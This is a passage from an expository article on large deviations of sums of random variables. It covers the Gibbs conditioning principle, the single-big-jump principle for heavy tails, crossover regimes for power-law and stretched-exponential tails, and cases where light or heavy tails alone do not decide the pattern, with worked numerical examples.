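Darwin and Fowler calculated the energy distribution of large systems by another method in 1922. E. T. Jaynes later turned the idea into a general rule of inference, the maximum-entropy principle, which is to choose the law with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known averages. If P is uniform on a finite set, this law also has the smallest KL divergence from P among them. Van Campenhout and Cover looked for a physical reason for the rule and found it in conditional probability. Lanford had already treated averages confined to an interval in 1973, and Zabell exact averages close to the mean in 1974. Van Campenhout and Cover used tilting to extend Zabell's result to exact averages far from the mean.

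Csiszár's *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) replaced the condition on the average with one given by any convex set of laws, and described the joint behaviour of all n summands. In 1987, Csiszár and colleagues extended the result to Markov chains, in which each variable depends on the one before it. The limit there is the Markov chain with the smallest divergence rate among those that meet the constraint.

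### Conditions

The principle needs a tilt that reaches the required mean, which some light-tailed laws lack. It also needs a single law that has the smallest relative entropy to the original law among those that meet the constraint. A convex constraint allows at most one such law, and "mean at least a" is convex because any mixture of two laws that meet it also meets it.

For a fair die, the constraint that the average be at most 2.5 or at least 4.5 is not convex, since an equal mixture of a law with mean 2.5 and one with mean 4.5 has mean 3.5. By symmetry, the downward and upward tilts have the same relative entropy with respect to the fair die. Grendar's extension of the principle gives an equal mixture of the two as the limit, so with probability one half all the throws follow the downward tilt, and otherwise they all follow the upward one. The throws are then no longer independent, because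 a six on one throw makes it more likely that the others follow the upward tilt.

Conditioning on an exact average also requires some regularity. Van Campenhout and Cover mention a variable with the values 0, π and 5. Its average over n draws can equal π only if every draw is π, so the conditional law puts all its weight on π, whatever the original probabilities were. Conditioning on an interval avoids this problem. For bounded summands, Lanford's theorem covers any interval that doesn't contain μ, and the conditional mean of a summand tends to the endpoint nearest to μ. For example, if the average of many throws of a fair die is between 4.5 and 5, the throws behave as if the average were 4.5.

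The principle can hold even when the average we condition on grows with n. *An Abelian theorem with application to the conditional Gibbs principle* (Cao, 2019) proves a version for distributions whose tails fall faster than any exponential. For densities that fall roughly like exp(-x^b), with b above 1, this version holds if the b-th power of the average grows more slowly than √n.

For heavy-tailed summands, tilting fails and the rate is zero. Laws with mean a can have arbitrarily small divergence from P, but never zero. Csiszár's theorem still applies in a generalised form, with P as the limit. Any fixed number of summands then look like independent draws from P, even though the average of all n is far above the mean of P.

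## The single-big-jump principle

For subexponential laws, the excess in a very large sum is almost always in a single summand.

Take n independent copies of a positive random variable X with a subexponential law. Let S be their sum and M the largest of them. As x grows with n fixed,

P(S > x) ≈ nP(X > x) ≈ P(M > x),

where ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. Both relations extend from two copies to n. Positive summands add up to more than x whenever one of them exceeds x, so the two relations together give

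P(M > x | S > x) → 1.

Suppose the sum of two independent summands exceeds x. If they are Pareto with smallest value 1 and α = 2, the probability that the larger one exceeds x by itself is 96% at x = 100. If they are exponential with mean 1, that probability is about 2/(1 + x), which is 18% at x = 10 and 2% at x = 100.

Deaths from earthquakes behave like the Pareto summands. Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022) discuss two unusually deadly years in their textbook chapter *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions*. Earthquakes killed an estimated 320,627 people in 2010, about 316,000 of them in Haiti. In 2011 they killed 22,053, including 20,896 in the Tōhoku earthquake in Japan.

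The single-big-jump principle has no agreed definition. Lehtomaa notes that some authors use the name whenever one variable dominates the sum, while others use it only for subexponential laws and their generalisations.

The same idea also applies to sums that grow over time. Suppose an insurer takes in more than it pays out by an average of a per month. Its accumulated loss is then a random walk with mean step -a. If the monthly losses have a suitably heavy tail, the probability that the accumulated loss ever exceeds a high level y is about

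(1/a) × the integral of P(monthly loss > z) over z from y to infinity.

Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005) explain this classical result with one jump in *The principle of a single big jump*. After n ordinary months the walk is near -na, so it takes a single loss of about y + na to lift it above y. Summing the probability of such a loss over all n gives the integral. With a tail of z⁻³ the integral is 1/(2ay²), which falls more slowly in y than the tail of one month's loss because the big loss can come in any of many months.

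### How large the sum must be

The definition of a subexponential law fixes n, whereas in Cramér's theorem the total grows with n. Until the 1960s, work on large deviations dealt only with light tails. Linnik, Heyde, A. V. Nagaev and S. V. Nagaev then studied heavy-tailed sums with growing n. From here on, each summand has mean zero unless stated otherwise, so x is the excess of the sum over its expected value.

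Cline and Hsing (2022), in *Large Deviation Probabilities for Sums of Random Variables*, prove that every subexponential law has a sequence of levels tₙ above which the relative error of the formula nP(X > x) tends to zero as n grows. Conversely, they prove that a law is subexponential if such levels exist and P(X > x + y)/P(X > x) tends to 1 for every fixed y. Their general proof shows that the levels exist but does not construct them.

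*Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2007) shows that two conditions determine the levels x at which the single-big-jump principle holds. First, the sum must be much less likely to reach x through many small steps than through one jump. Second, the probability that a single summand exceeds x must barely change when x shifts by the sum's typical fluctuation, which is about √n for n summands with variance 1.

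The proof uses a cut-off h and groups outcomes by how many summands exceed it. For a subexponential law, h can be chosen so that outcomes with two or more such summands are negligible. If no summand exceeds h, the sum can only become large through many small steps, which the first condition rules out. In the remaining outcomes, exactly one summand exceeds h. The others add up to something of order √n, so this summand must exceed x, give or take a few multiples of √n. By the second condition, the probability that a given summand does so is close to P(X > x). Any of the n summands can be the large one, so the total probability is close to nP(X > x).

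Denisov and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the first condition. If the variance is 1, many small steps reach x with a probability of about exp(-x²/(2n)). This is smaller than nP(X > x) if x² is larger than -2n log[nP(X > x)]. The threshold this gives for x is usually slightly too low, so the proofs need a small margin.

Cline and Hsing use the method behind the Chernoff bound to bound the probability that the sum exceeds x without any summand close to x. They replace every summand above a level just below x with zero, which keeps the expectation of exp(sX) finite. They choose s slightly larger than A/x, where A = -log[nP(X > x)], so the factor exp(-sx) in Markov's inequality is smaller than nP(X > x). When the tail is heavy enough, multiplying this factor by the expectation of exp(s × the truncated sum) still gives a bound smaller than nP(X > x). The argument works for power tails and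 for the log-normal distribution.

The second condition is easy to check for a given tail. With n = 10,000 and variance 1, the sum ordinarily fluctuates by about 100. For a tail of x⁻³, lowering the level from 5,000 to 4,900 raises the tail probability by only 6%, but lowering it from 500 to 400 nearly doubles it. The fluctuations of the other summands therefore matter at x = 500. A positive fluctuation raises the chance that one jump carries the sum past 500 by more than an equal negative fluctuation lowers it, so the overall probability of passing 500 with one jump is about a third higher than nP(X > x).

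Which condition is stricter depends on the tail:

- For power tails with finite variance it is the first. The second holds as soon as x is large compared with √n, whereas the first requires a multiple of √(n log n).
- For the log-normal distribution it is narrowly the second. The first holds from some multiple of √n log n, but the second requires x to be large compared with √n log n. Cline and Hsing's method needs a little more, with x large compared with √n (log n)^1.5.
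- For stretched-exponential tails it is also the second.

Some subexponential tails, such as one that falls like exp(-x/log x), are so close to exponential that the formula has almost no practical use for large n. Denisov and colleagues prove the formula for this tail only where log x is large compared with √n. For n = 100, x must be far beyond e¹⁰ (about 22,000), although the standard deviation of the sum is only 10. Even at x = 22,000, lowering x by 10 multiplies the tail by about 2.5.

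### What the summands look like

The tail formula gives the probability of a large sum. *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (Armendáriz and Loulakis, 2009) describes all n summands when the sum is large. If S > x and the largest summand is moved to the last place, the joint law of the summands is close to that of n independent variables, where the first n - 1 follow the original law of X and the last follows the law of X conditional on X > x. By symmetry, the largest summand is equally likely to have been in any of the n positions.

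"Close" here means close in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two laws. This distance tends to zero as x grows with n fixed. It also tends to zero as n grows, provided x stays above a certain threshold, which in most known cases is the one above which the tail formula holds.

Under the single-big-jump principle, the n - 1 summands other than the largest jointly behave approximately like independent draws from their original law. Any limit theorem for ordinary samples therefore applies to them. For instance, the second-largest summand behaves like the largest of n - 1 ordinary draws. Under the Gibbs principle, by contrast, every summand changes its law, and independence holds only for blocks that are small compared with n.

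The 100 waiting times with mean 1 and a total of at least 200 can be compared with 100 Pareto summands that have smallest value 1, α = 3 and a total of at least 250. The Pareto summands have mean 1.5, which is not subtracted here, so their expected total is 150. In both cases the total is at least 100 above its expected value.

| Given the large total | Exponential summands | Pareto summands |
|---|---|---|
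| Mean of a summand other than the largest | about 2 (usually 1) | about 1.5 (as usual) |
| Typical size of the largest summand | about 10 | about 130 |
| Average amount by which the total passes the level | about 2 | about 50 |

Armendáriz and Loulakis give two proofs. The second compares two densities, both relative to the law of n independent draws from the original distribution. The conditional law of the summands given S > x has density 1/P(S > x) where S > x, and zero elsewhere. In the candidate for its limit, one of the n positions is chosen at random, that summand is drawn from the law of X given X > x, and the others are drawn independently from the original distribution. This law has density N/[nP(X > x)], where N is the number of summands above x.

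Where S > x and N = 1, the two densities are 1/P(S > x) and 1/[nP(X > x)], and their ratio tends to 1 by the tail formula. Three other kinds of outcome remain. The sum may exceed x when no summand does, but the tail formula implies that this is rare among large sums. Two or more summands may exceed x, but the probability of this is of order [nP(X > x)]², which is negligible next to nP(X > x). Finally, one summand may exceed x while the others keep the total from exceeding x, but this is also rare because the tail barely changes over the range in which the others fluctuate.

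The theorem also explains how a law with a much higher mean can be so close in KL divergence to a heavy-tailed original. A summand picked at random from the n has the original law with probability 1 - 1/n and is the jump with probability 1/n. For the 100 Pareto summands, this mixture has a mean of about 3, twice the original mean, but its divergence from the original law is only 0.083 nats. With 10,000 summands and a total of at least 25,000, the mean again doubles and the divergence is 0.0017 nats. Doubling the mean of an exponential law requires a divergence of at least 0.307 nats, however many summands there are.

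The distribution of the jump's size depends on how exactly we know the total. If we know only that S > x, the jump is nearly independent of the other summands. For a power tail, it exceeds x by an amount comparable to x. For a log-normal tail, the excess is approximately exponential, with a mean small compared with x. If we know the total exactly, the jump equals the total minus the other summands, so it fluctuates as much as their sum does, which is of order √n when the summands have finite variance.

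These results assume independent summands. If all n summands were copies of a single draw, they would all be large together and the principle would fail. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies how much dependence the summands can have before this happens. It gives conditions under which one jump still accounts for a large sum when the summands depend on each other only through a shared random background, as a year's insurance claims might through the weather. In one of its examples, a single jump accounts for only a positive fraction of the large sums.

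### Power tails with finite variance

When the summands have a power tail with finite variance, the size of the deviation determines which pattern occurs. Moderately large sums come from many small contributions, because the central limit theorem applies, but much larger sums come from one jump.

Let X have variance σ² and a tail that falls like x^(-β), with β above 2. S. V. Nagaev (1979), in *Large Deviations of Sums of Independent Random Variables*, has a formula that covers both patterns. As Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2024), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, state it, for x of at least √n,

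P(S ≥ x) ≈ G(x/(σ√n)) + nP(X > x),

where G(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The first term is the probability of a collective deviation and the second that of a jump. The relative error of each term vanishes as n grows. The formula requires a finite moment of some order above 2, which the right tail already guarantees on its own side, so in effect this restricts only the left tail.

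The Gaussian term falls roughly like exp(-x²/(2σ²n)). The jump term falls only as a power of x, and when x is √n times a logarithmic factor, it is roughly n^(1 - β/2). Setting the two exponents equal gives x²/(2σ²n) = (β/2 - 1) log n, so the jump takes over near

x = σ√((β - 2) n log n).

Suppose n = 10,000, the variance is 1 and P(X > x) = x⁻³ for large x. The standard deviation of the sum is 100, and the jump term is 10,000/x³.

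| x | Gaussian term | Jump term | Share of the jump term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.023 | 0.00125 | 5% |
| 300 | 0.00135 | 0.00037 | 22% |
| 350 | 0.00023 | 0.00023 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.000032 | 0.00016 | 83% |
| 500 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.6% |

An excess of 200 therefore usually comes from many small deviations, with each summand contributing an extra 0.02 on average. An excess of 500 almost always comes from one jump. The Gaussian term alone gives about the right probability for an excess of 200, but underestimates the probability of an excess of 500 by a factor of nearly 300.

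The two terms are equal at 350, whereas the threshold formula gives 303. The difference comes from slowly growing terms that the formula leaves out. Berger and colleagues include them. If the tail is exactly x^(-β) for large x, define

γ = x²/(2σ²n) - (β/2 - 1) log n - ((β - 1)/2) log log n.

If γ tends to a limit as n grows, then

P(S ≥ x)/[nP(X > x)] → 1 + c exp(-γ), where c = σ^β (β - 2)^((β-1)/2)/√(2π).

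The single-jump formula is accurate exactly when γ tends to infinity. In the example, c is 0.40, and the two terms are equal when c exp(-γ) = 1. This happens at x = 344, close to the value from the table.

The crossover rises slowly with n when measured in standard deviations of the sum, from 3.5 at n = 10,000 to about 4.2 at n = 1,000,000. The corresponding average excess per summand falls from 0.035 to 0.0042. Any fixed average excess therefore lies beyond the crossover once n is large enough, which is consistent with the zero rate in Cramér's theorem.

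### At the threshold

Berger and colleagues prove that near the crossover, a large sum comes from either one big jump or many small deviations, rather than from a mixture in which a medium-sized jump supplies half of the excess. Let s be the limiting share of the jump term in the total probability, so that s = 1/(1 + c exp(-γ)) in the case above. Given S ≥ x, the ratio M/S tends to 1 with probability s and to 0 with probability 1 - s. If s = 1/2, half of the large sums contain a jump that accounts for almost the whole excess, and in the other half every summand's contribution is negligible.

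Berger and colleagues also remove the summand largest in absolute value and compare the rest with n - 1 ordinary draws. The total variation distance between the two tends to 1 - s. If there is a jump, the remaining summands are indistinguishable from an ordinary sample in the limit. Without a jump, each summand shifts only slightly, but a test on all of them together can detect the shift almost perfectly. In the example, an excess of 350 without a jump raises the mean of each summand by only 0.035, but over 10,000 summands this amounts to 3.5 standard deviations of the sum.

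The two patterns also differ in how far the sum goes past x. After a collective deviation, the overshoot is approximately exponential and averages about 25 for x = 350. After a jump, it follows a Pareto law on the scale of x and averages about 175 for the same x. Much of the jump term in P(S ≥ 350) therefore comes from sums far above 350, which don't count if the sum must be 350. This makes the crossover higher when the total is known exactly. Among sums very close to 350, collective deviations are about four times as common as jumps, and the two are equally common only near 404.

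How the largest summand behaves in a collective deviation is still partly conjectural. Berger and colleagues expect it to have the same limiting distribution as the largest summand in a sample with no condition on the sum. In the example, the median of the largest summand in such an unconditioned sample is about 24.

### Heavier power tails

Nagaev's formula requires more than a finite variance. Rozovskii weakened this requirement in 1990. Berger and colleagues extend the description of the two patterns to β = 2, where the variance can be infinite but the suitably scaled sum still has a Gaussian limit. For an integer-valued variable whose tail falls like x⁻², the sum typically fluctuates on the scale √(n log n) instead of √n. Under a mild regularity condition, the crossover is near √(2n log n log log n), only slightly further out than the typical fluctuations.

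For β below 2, every sum that is large compared with its ordinary fluctuations comes from one jump, so large deviations have no collective regime. These fluctuations are of order n^(1/β), up to slowly varying factors, as is the largest summand. Berger and colleagues show that the other n - 1 summands approach an ordinary sample exactly when x is large compared with the fluctuations.

Physicists know the same transition as condensation in the zero-range process, a model of particles that hop between sites. A site loses particles at a rate that depends only on how many it holds. If this rate is 1 + b/k for a site with k particles, the occupation numbers in equilibrium behave like independent variables with probabilities proportional to k^(-b), conditioned on their exact total. When b is above 2 and the density of particles exceeds a critical value, all the excess particles collect on one site,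 which corresponds to the single big jump.

At the critical density, the number of excess particles determines whether such a condensate forms. For b above 3, Armendáriz, Großkinsky and Loulakis found a range of particle totals in which a condensate forms with probability strictly between 0 and 1. Berger and colleagues extend this result to b = 3. For b between 2 and 3, they show that a condensate appears as soon as the excess is large compared with the ordinary fluctuations in the number of particles.

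## Stretched-exponential tails, where the two mechanisms compete

With a power tail, a large sum comes from either a collective deviation or a single jump that supplies nearly the whole excess. Stretched-exponential tails, which fall like exp(-q x^a) with a between 0 and 1, also allow a combination of the two, in which one summand jumps and all the others shift a little. Such tails arise easily from light ones. For example, the cube of a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x when the variable exceeds the cube root of x, so the tail of the cube falls roughly like exp(-x^(2/3)/2).

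With a stretched-exponential tail, all moments of the positive part are finite, as they are for a light tail, but Cramér's theorem gives only a rate of zero. Lehtomaa points out in *Large deviations of means of heavy-tailed random variables with finite moments* that most research has dealt with either light tails or extremely heavy ones, and calls the distributions in between "relatively little understood". The log-normal distribution also belongs to this middle group.

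Lehtomaa obtains a useful rate function at the slower speed q n^a. If the summands have mean zero and a light lower tail, the probability that their average exceeds c is roughly exp(-q (cn)^a) for every positive c. The rate function c^a is concave, whereas Cramér's is always convex. With a = 1/2, doubling c multiplies the negative log-probability by only 1.41, while for light-tailed summands it at least doubles.

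That result concerns totals proportional to n, and for large n a jump is by far the more likely way to reach them. Collective deviations and jumps have similar log-probabilities only at smaller totals.

### Three ranges

As before, let the summands have mean zero and variance σ², and let x be the level their sum has to reach. Let the exponent a be 1 - ε, so that the tail falls like exp(-q x^(1-ε)). When ε is small, the tail is almost exponential.

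A collective deviation costs about x²/(2σ²n) nats, as it would for Gaussian summands. Only the variance matters, because each summand has to shift by just x/n on average, and this tends to zero in the range of interest. A jump costs about q x^(1-ε). Without the constants, the two costs are equal when

x²/n = x^(1-ε), which gives x^(1+ε) = n, or x = n^(1/(1+ε)).

A. V. Nagaev analysed these sums in the 1960s (the formula for power tails comes from S. V. Nagaev). He needed five ranges of x to describe the probability exactly. Brosset and colleagues need only three, because they ask only for the leading term of its logarithm:

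| Size of x | -log P(S ≥ x), to leading order |
|---|---|
| Between √n and n^(1/(1+ε)), and far from both | x²/(2σ²n) |
| A constant multiple of n^(1/(1+ε)) | the cheapest mixture of the two mechanisms |
| Far above n^(1/(1+ε)) | q x^(1-ε) |

For ε = 1/2 the crossover is proportional to n^(2/3). The standard deviation of the sum is σ√n, so the crossover measured in standard deviations grows like n^(1/6). With q = σ = 1 and a million summands, it is at 15 standard deviations, compared with about 4.2 in the earlier power-tail example. Collective deviations therefore account for a much wider range of large sums here. As ε approaches 0, the crossover scale approaches n, which is the scale of Cramér's theorem.

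### How the excess is shared

Suppose that the summands carry a share t of the total collectively and that one of them supplies the rest in a jump. The jump and the sum of the others are independent, so their costs add up to

(tx)²/(2σ²n) + q((1 - t)x)^(1-ε).

Brosset and colleagues prove that the cheapest t determines the probability at the crossover scale. For x = C n^(1/(1+ε)) with a fixed C, dividing the costs by x²/n gives

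(n/x²) log P(S ≥ x) → -min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of [q(1 - t)^(1-ε)/C^(1+ε) + t²/(2σ²)].

The proof sorts the outcomes by the number of summands above x^ε. If there are none, tilting works again. The required tilt s is of order x/n, so for a summand X below x^ε the product sX is at most of order x^(1+ε)/n, which stays bounded. The moment-generating function of the truncated summands then depends, to leading order, only on their variance, which makes the negative log-probability quadratic in x. If exactly one summand exceeds x^ε, the most likely way to divide x between it and the rest gives the formula. Further jumps don't make the large sum more likely, because the negative log-probability of a jump is concave in its size.

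A mixture of the two mechanisms can be more likely than either alone because of how their negative log-probabilities grow. Starting from a pure jump, shifting a small amount to the other summands reduces the jump term and adds almost nothing to the collective term, which is quadratic and therefore flat at zero. A pure jump is therefore never the most likely option at this scale. Adding a very small jump to a purely collective deviation always increases the total negative log-probability, because the slope of y^(1-ε) is infinite at y = 0. So as x grows, the jump can't develop gradually from zero and must first appear at a substantial size.

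That size follows from two conditions. Let y be the jump. At the best mixture, moving a little of the excess between the jump and the rest must leave the cost unchanged:

(x - y)/(σ²n) = q(1 - ε)y^(-ε).

At the critical total, the mixture must also cost the same as a purely collective deviation:

x²/(2σ²n) = q y^(1-ε) + (x - y)²/(2σ²n).

Eliminating q gives y = 2εx/(1 + ε). The optimum thus switches abruptly from t = 1 to t = (1 - ε)/(1 + ε), and this happens at

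C = (1 + ε)(qσ²/(2ε)^ε)^(1/(1+ε)).

Beyond this value, t falls towards zero and the jump accounts for a growing share of the excess. Its share at the switch depends only on ε, and is 18% for ε = 0.1, 67% for ε = 0.5 and 95% for ε = 0.9. The jump is therefore modest at first when the tail is close to exponential.

Armendáriz, Grosskinsky and Loulakis (2009), in *Zero-range condensation at criticality*, show that the summands divide the excess in this way. They study the zero-range process with a departure rate of 1 + b/k^λ at a site holding k particles. For λ between 0 and 1, the occupation numbers have stretched-exponential tails with ε = λ. As the number of excess particles passes the critical value, the fullest site's share of them jumps from 0 to 2λ/(1 + λ), the same fraction as above. This share approaches 1 only when the excess is many times the critical value. The remaining excess particles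 spread evenly over the other sites. Very close to the critical value, the share can be near either 0 or 2λ/(1 + λ), with probabilities that depend on lower-order terms in the number of particles.

The formula doesn't depend on fine details of the distribution. *Large deviation results for triangular arrays of semiexponential random variables* (Klein, Lagnoux and Petit, 2020) proves it for summands whose distribution changes with n and need not have a density. Such sums occur in the analysis of hashing, a method of storing data in tables.

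### An example with 1,000 summands

With ε = 1/2, q = σ = 1 and n = 1,000, the critical constant is 1.5, so the critical total is 1.5 × 1,000^(2/3) = 150, or 4.7 standard deviations. To leading order, the negative log-probability of a collective deviation of 150 is 150²/2,000 = 11.25. A jump of 100 combined with a collective deviation of 50 gives the same value, √100 + 50²/2,000 = 11.25. A single jump of 150 gives √150 ≈ 12.25.

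| Total | Cost if all collective | Best jump | Cost with the best jump | Cost of a pure jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 7.20 | 47 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| 150 | 11.25 | 100 | 11.25 | 12.25 |
| 200 | 20.00 | 161 | 13.45 | 14.14 |
| 300 | 45.00 | 270 | 16.88 | 17.32 |

At 120, the jump of 47 is the most likely of the substantial jumps, but having no jump at all is more likely still. Below about 119 this local optimum disappears, and larger jumps are always less likely.

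At the critical total of 150, the most likely arrangements have no jump or a jump of 100, and the sizes in between are less likely. The least likely of these is a jump of about 13, with a negative log-probability of 12.99. This is 1.74 more than for the two most likely arrangements, a factor of only 5.7 in probability, so intermediate jumps would not be especially rare. But all these negative log-probabilities grow like n^(1/3). With a million summands the difference is 17.4, a factor of about 36 million, and the two arrangements are sharply separated.

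The figure of 150 is also only a rough guide to where sums of 1,000 such variables change over, because the theorem leaves out any factor whose logarithm is small compared with n^(1/3). One such factor is n, the number of summands that could jump, which makes a jump more likely. For n = 1,000, log n is 6.9, more than half of the 11.25 that the theorem gives for minus the log-probability at the changeover. For a billion summands, log n is only 21, compared with 1,125.

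### Corrections to the single jump

Even far above the crossover, the simple formula nP(X > x) can be well below the true probability, because the other summands can help. If they add up to Y, the jump has to supply only x - Y, which is more probable than x by a factor of about exp(q(1 - ε)Y/x^ε). Averaging this factor over an approximately Gaussian Y with variance σ²n gives

exp(σ²n q²(1 - ε)²/(2x^(2ε))).

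In the example with 1,000 summands, this is exp(125/x). At x = 300 the exponent is 0.42, close to the 0.44 reduction the table shows for the best mixture relative to a pure jump.

This factor tends to 1 only if x is large compared with n^(1/(2ε)), which is beyond the crossover. For ε = 1/2, the crossover is at the scale n^(2/3), but the simple formula becomes exact only when x is large compared with n. The same boundary follows from the condition of Denisov and colleagues that the tail must barely change when x shifts by √n. Between the two scales, the one-jump formula gives the leading term of the log-probability, but the probability itself needs a correction.

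In *Beyond the Big Jump*, Bassanoni and Hamdi (2026) extend this correction to a series. They write the density of the sum as an integral over all the ways to divide x among the summands. For large x, the main contributions come from n small regions, in each of which a different summand supplies nearly all of x. Expanding around these regions gives the single-jump formula, followed by successive corrections for the fluctuations of the other n - 1 summands. The first correction agrees with the factor above and, when x is far above the crossover, with the first correction in the full rate function.

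They find that the single-jump formula converges slowly when the exponent a = 1 - ε is close to 1. The leading correction to the log-probability shrinks in proportion to 1/x^(2ε), where x is the total. Doubling x therefore halves the correction when a = 0.5, but x must increase 32-fold to halve it when a = 0.9. For 30 summands with variance 1 and a total of 30, which is 5.5 standard deviations, this correction multiplies the single-jump estimate by about 4 when a = 0.5. When a = 0.9, it multiplies the estimate by nearly 300,000, and further terms are needed.

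Adding terms doesn't always improve the approximation, because the series diverges. At a given x the terms first shrink and then grow, so Bassanoni and Hamdi stop at the smallest one. The truncated series matches simulations of 30 summands well into the crossover region, for exponents of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9.

Burov (2026), in *A Gaussian-Remainder Hierarchy for Sums of Random Variables with Big-Jump Statistics*, starts from the Gaussian centre instead. The first approximation beyond the Gaussian keeps the exact distribution of one summand and replaces the sum of the others with a Gaussian. It adds up the n choices of that summand, then subtracts the extra copies of the Gaussian part. This formula already reproduces the limiting rate function, including the abrupt switch between the two mechanisms.

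Burov compares the approximation with exact numerical densities for sums of 10, 50, 100 and 500 variables with density exp(-√|x|)/4. It works well in the centre and in the far tail, but with 500 summands it is clearly too low near the crossover. Keeping the exact distribution of two summands reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Burov concludes that several unusually large summands contribute there. The limit theorem, in which at most one summand stands out, therefore doesn't fully describe the crossover at finite n.

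### When several totals must be large

An insurer that tracks fire and flood losses separately may ask how both could be extreme in the same year. Each event is then a vector with one entry per type of loss. In *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables*, Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel (2026) find that for independent random vectors with k coordinates, at most k jumps are needed for such an outcome. They call this the few-big-jumps principle.

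Their starting point is the cost of a single vector. Let t be a vector of positive numbers, and suppose that one random vector exceeds xt in every coordinate with probability roughly exp(-x^a J(t)), where a is between 0 and 1. The lower tails must not be heavier than the upper ones. If x is large compared with n^(1/(2-a)), which is the scale n^(1/(1+ε)) from before, the sum of n such vectors exceeds xt in every coordinate with probability roughly exp(-x^a I(t)), where

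I(t) = min of J(t₁) + ... + J(t_k) over all non-negative vectors t₁, ..., t_k that add up to t.

Each nonzero piece represents one jump, which can contribute to several coordinates. For k = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary case of a single big jump.

To see why k jumps are enough, suppose that three jumps together produce the required total in two coordinates. Three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so we can lengthen some of the jumps and shorten others, or do the reverse, without changing their directions or the total. Each jump's negative log-probability is proportional to its length raised to the power a, so the sum over the jumps is concave as we make this change. A concave function on an interval is smallest at an end, and at either end one of the jumps has shrunk to zero. Two jumps can therefore give the same total with no larger a negative log-probability. With k coordinates,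 repeating this argument reduces any larger number of jumps to at most k.

Whether a large sum of random vectors takes more than one big jump depends on how the coordinates are related. In one example, each vector has a random size R with P(R ≥ r) = exp(-√r). The vector adds R to one of two coordinates, chosen at random, and δR to the other, where δ is between 0 and 1. Independent random signs keep the means at zero. For one vector to bring both totals to n, its size must be at least n/δ, and the probability of this decays like exp(-√(n/δ)). Two vectors of size about n, one for each coordinate, can do the same with a probability that decays like exp(-2√n). For large n, two jumps are therefore more likely than one when δ is below 1/4.

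This comparison slightly underestimates the probability of two jumps, because each jump also adds a little to the other coordinate. Two jumps of size n/(1 + δ) are therefore enough, and they are more likely than a single jump for every δ below 1/3. For n = 100 and δ = 0.04, the negative log-probability is about 50 for a single jump and 19.6 for a pair.

One jump remains the typical cause if a single event can easily raise all the coordinates together. Gantert and colleagues mention a multivariate Weibull distribution, which engineers use for components exposed to common shocks. In its simplest two-coordinate version, one vector exceeds x in both coordinates with probability exp(-3x^a), and exceeds x in a given coordinate with probability exp(-2x^a). Separate jumps in two vectors, one for each coordinate, therefore have probability exp(-4x^a), which makes them less likely than one shared jump.

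Below the crossover scale, the sum of the vectors behaves like a Gaussian vector, and the rate function depends only on the covariances. Gantert and colleagues leave the problem open for more than one coordinate at the crossover, where a collective shift might combine with several jumps.

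## Cases where light and heavy do not settle the matter

When a sum is unusually large, the excess usually comes from many summands if they are light-tailed and from a single one if they are heavy-tailed. But some light-tailed summands produce one big jump, and a cap or a shared cause can stop heavy-tailed summands from producing exactly one.

### Two summands with a known total

If two independent exponential variables with the same mean have a known total, every split of that total is equally likely, so they follow neither pattern. The probability that one of them makes up more than 90% of the total is 20%, whether the total is 10 or 10 million.

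Lehtomaa shows that gamma summands behave similarly. Their density is proportional to x^(a-1) exp(-x) for some positive a, and a = 1 gives the exponential distribution. The first summand's share z of the total then has a density proportional to z^(a-1) (1 - z)^(a-1), which is a beta distribution. This density doesn't depend on the total, so the split never concentrates, however large the total is. The summands are light-tailed for both a = 10 and a = 0.1, but they split the total differently. For a = 10, the share has mean one half and standard deviation 0.11. For a = 0.1, one summand holds more than 90% of the total with probability 81%.

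Lehtomaa's main example is a pair of densities on the positive numbers, one proportional to exp(-x - √x) and the other to exp(-x + √x). Both are light-tailed, since their moment-generating functions are finite for s below 1. The second has a much heavier tail and is about 80 million times as large as the first at x = 100, but only the first produces jumps. As the total of two summands grows, one of them makes up nearly all of it under the first density, whereas each makes up about half under the second.

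The tilting factor exp(-x) cancels out once the total is known, because it contributes the same amount however the total is divided. Two summands with density proportional to exp(-x - √x) therefore divide a known total in the same way as two heavy-tailed summands with density proportional to exp(-√x). For a total of 100, √x₁ + √x₂ is 10 for a single jump and 14.1 for an even split, so the jump has 63 times the density of the even split. For exp(-x + √x), the square roots have the opposite sign, so the even split has 63 times the density of the jump.

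The outcome therefore depends on the curvature of the logarithm of the density. A density is log-convex if its logarithm curves upwards, which makes c(x) concave, and log-concave if its logarithm curves downwards. Lehtomaa proves that one summand makes up nearly all of a large sum if the density is log-convex for all large x, and that the summands contribute about equally if it is log-concave there. Both results require the density of a summand's share of the total to tend to zero everywhere except at the limiting shares.

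Gamma densities don't meet this requirement. The second derivative of their logarithm is (1 - a)/x², which is positive when the shape parameter a is below 1, but the coefficient 1 - a is always less than 1. For a power-law density x^(-α), the second derivative of the logarithm is α/x² with α above 1, which is just enough to push the share towards 0 or 1.

For waiting times, the criterion is related to the failure rate, which is the density divided by the tail. It measures how likely a wait is to end now, given that it has lasted until now. Log-convex densities have decreasing failure rates, so a wait that has already been long tends to continue for longer. For exp(-x - √x) the rate falls towards 1 and is about 1.05 at x = 100, while for exp(-x + √x) it rises towards 1 and is about 0.95 there. (Lehtomaa's aside on failure rates has the two directions the wrong way round, but the results on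 splits don't depend on it.)

The answer also changes if we know something other than the total. Klar (2024), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, fixes the smaller of two summands at a high level u. For stretched-exponential tails, the larger summand is then also close to u, even though one summand would dominate if we knew only that the total was large. For Pareto summands, the relative sizes have the same distribution at every u, and with α = 2 the difference between the summands averages 23% of their sum. The tails must be heavier still for one summand to typically dwarf the other when both are large, which Klar calls a "single huge jump".

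### When tilting runs out

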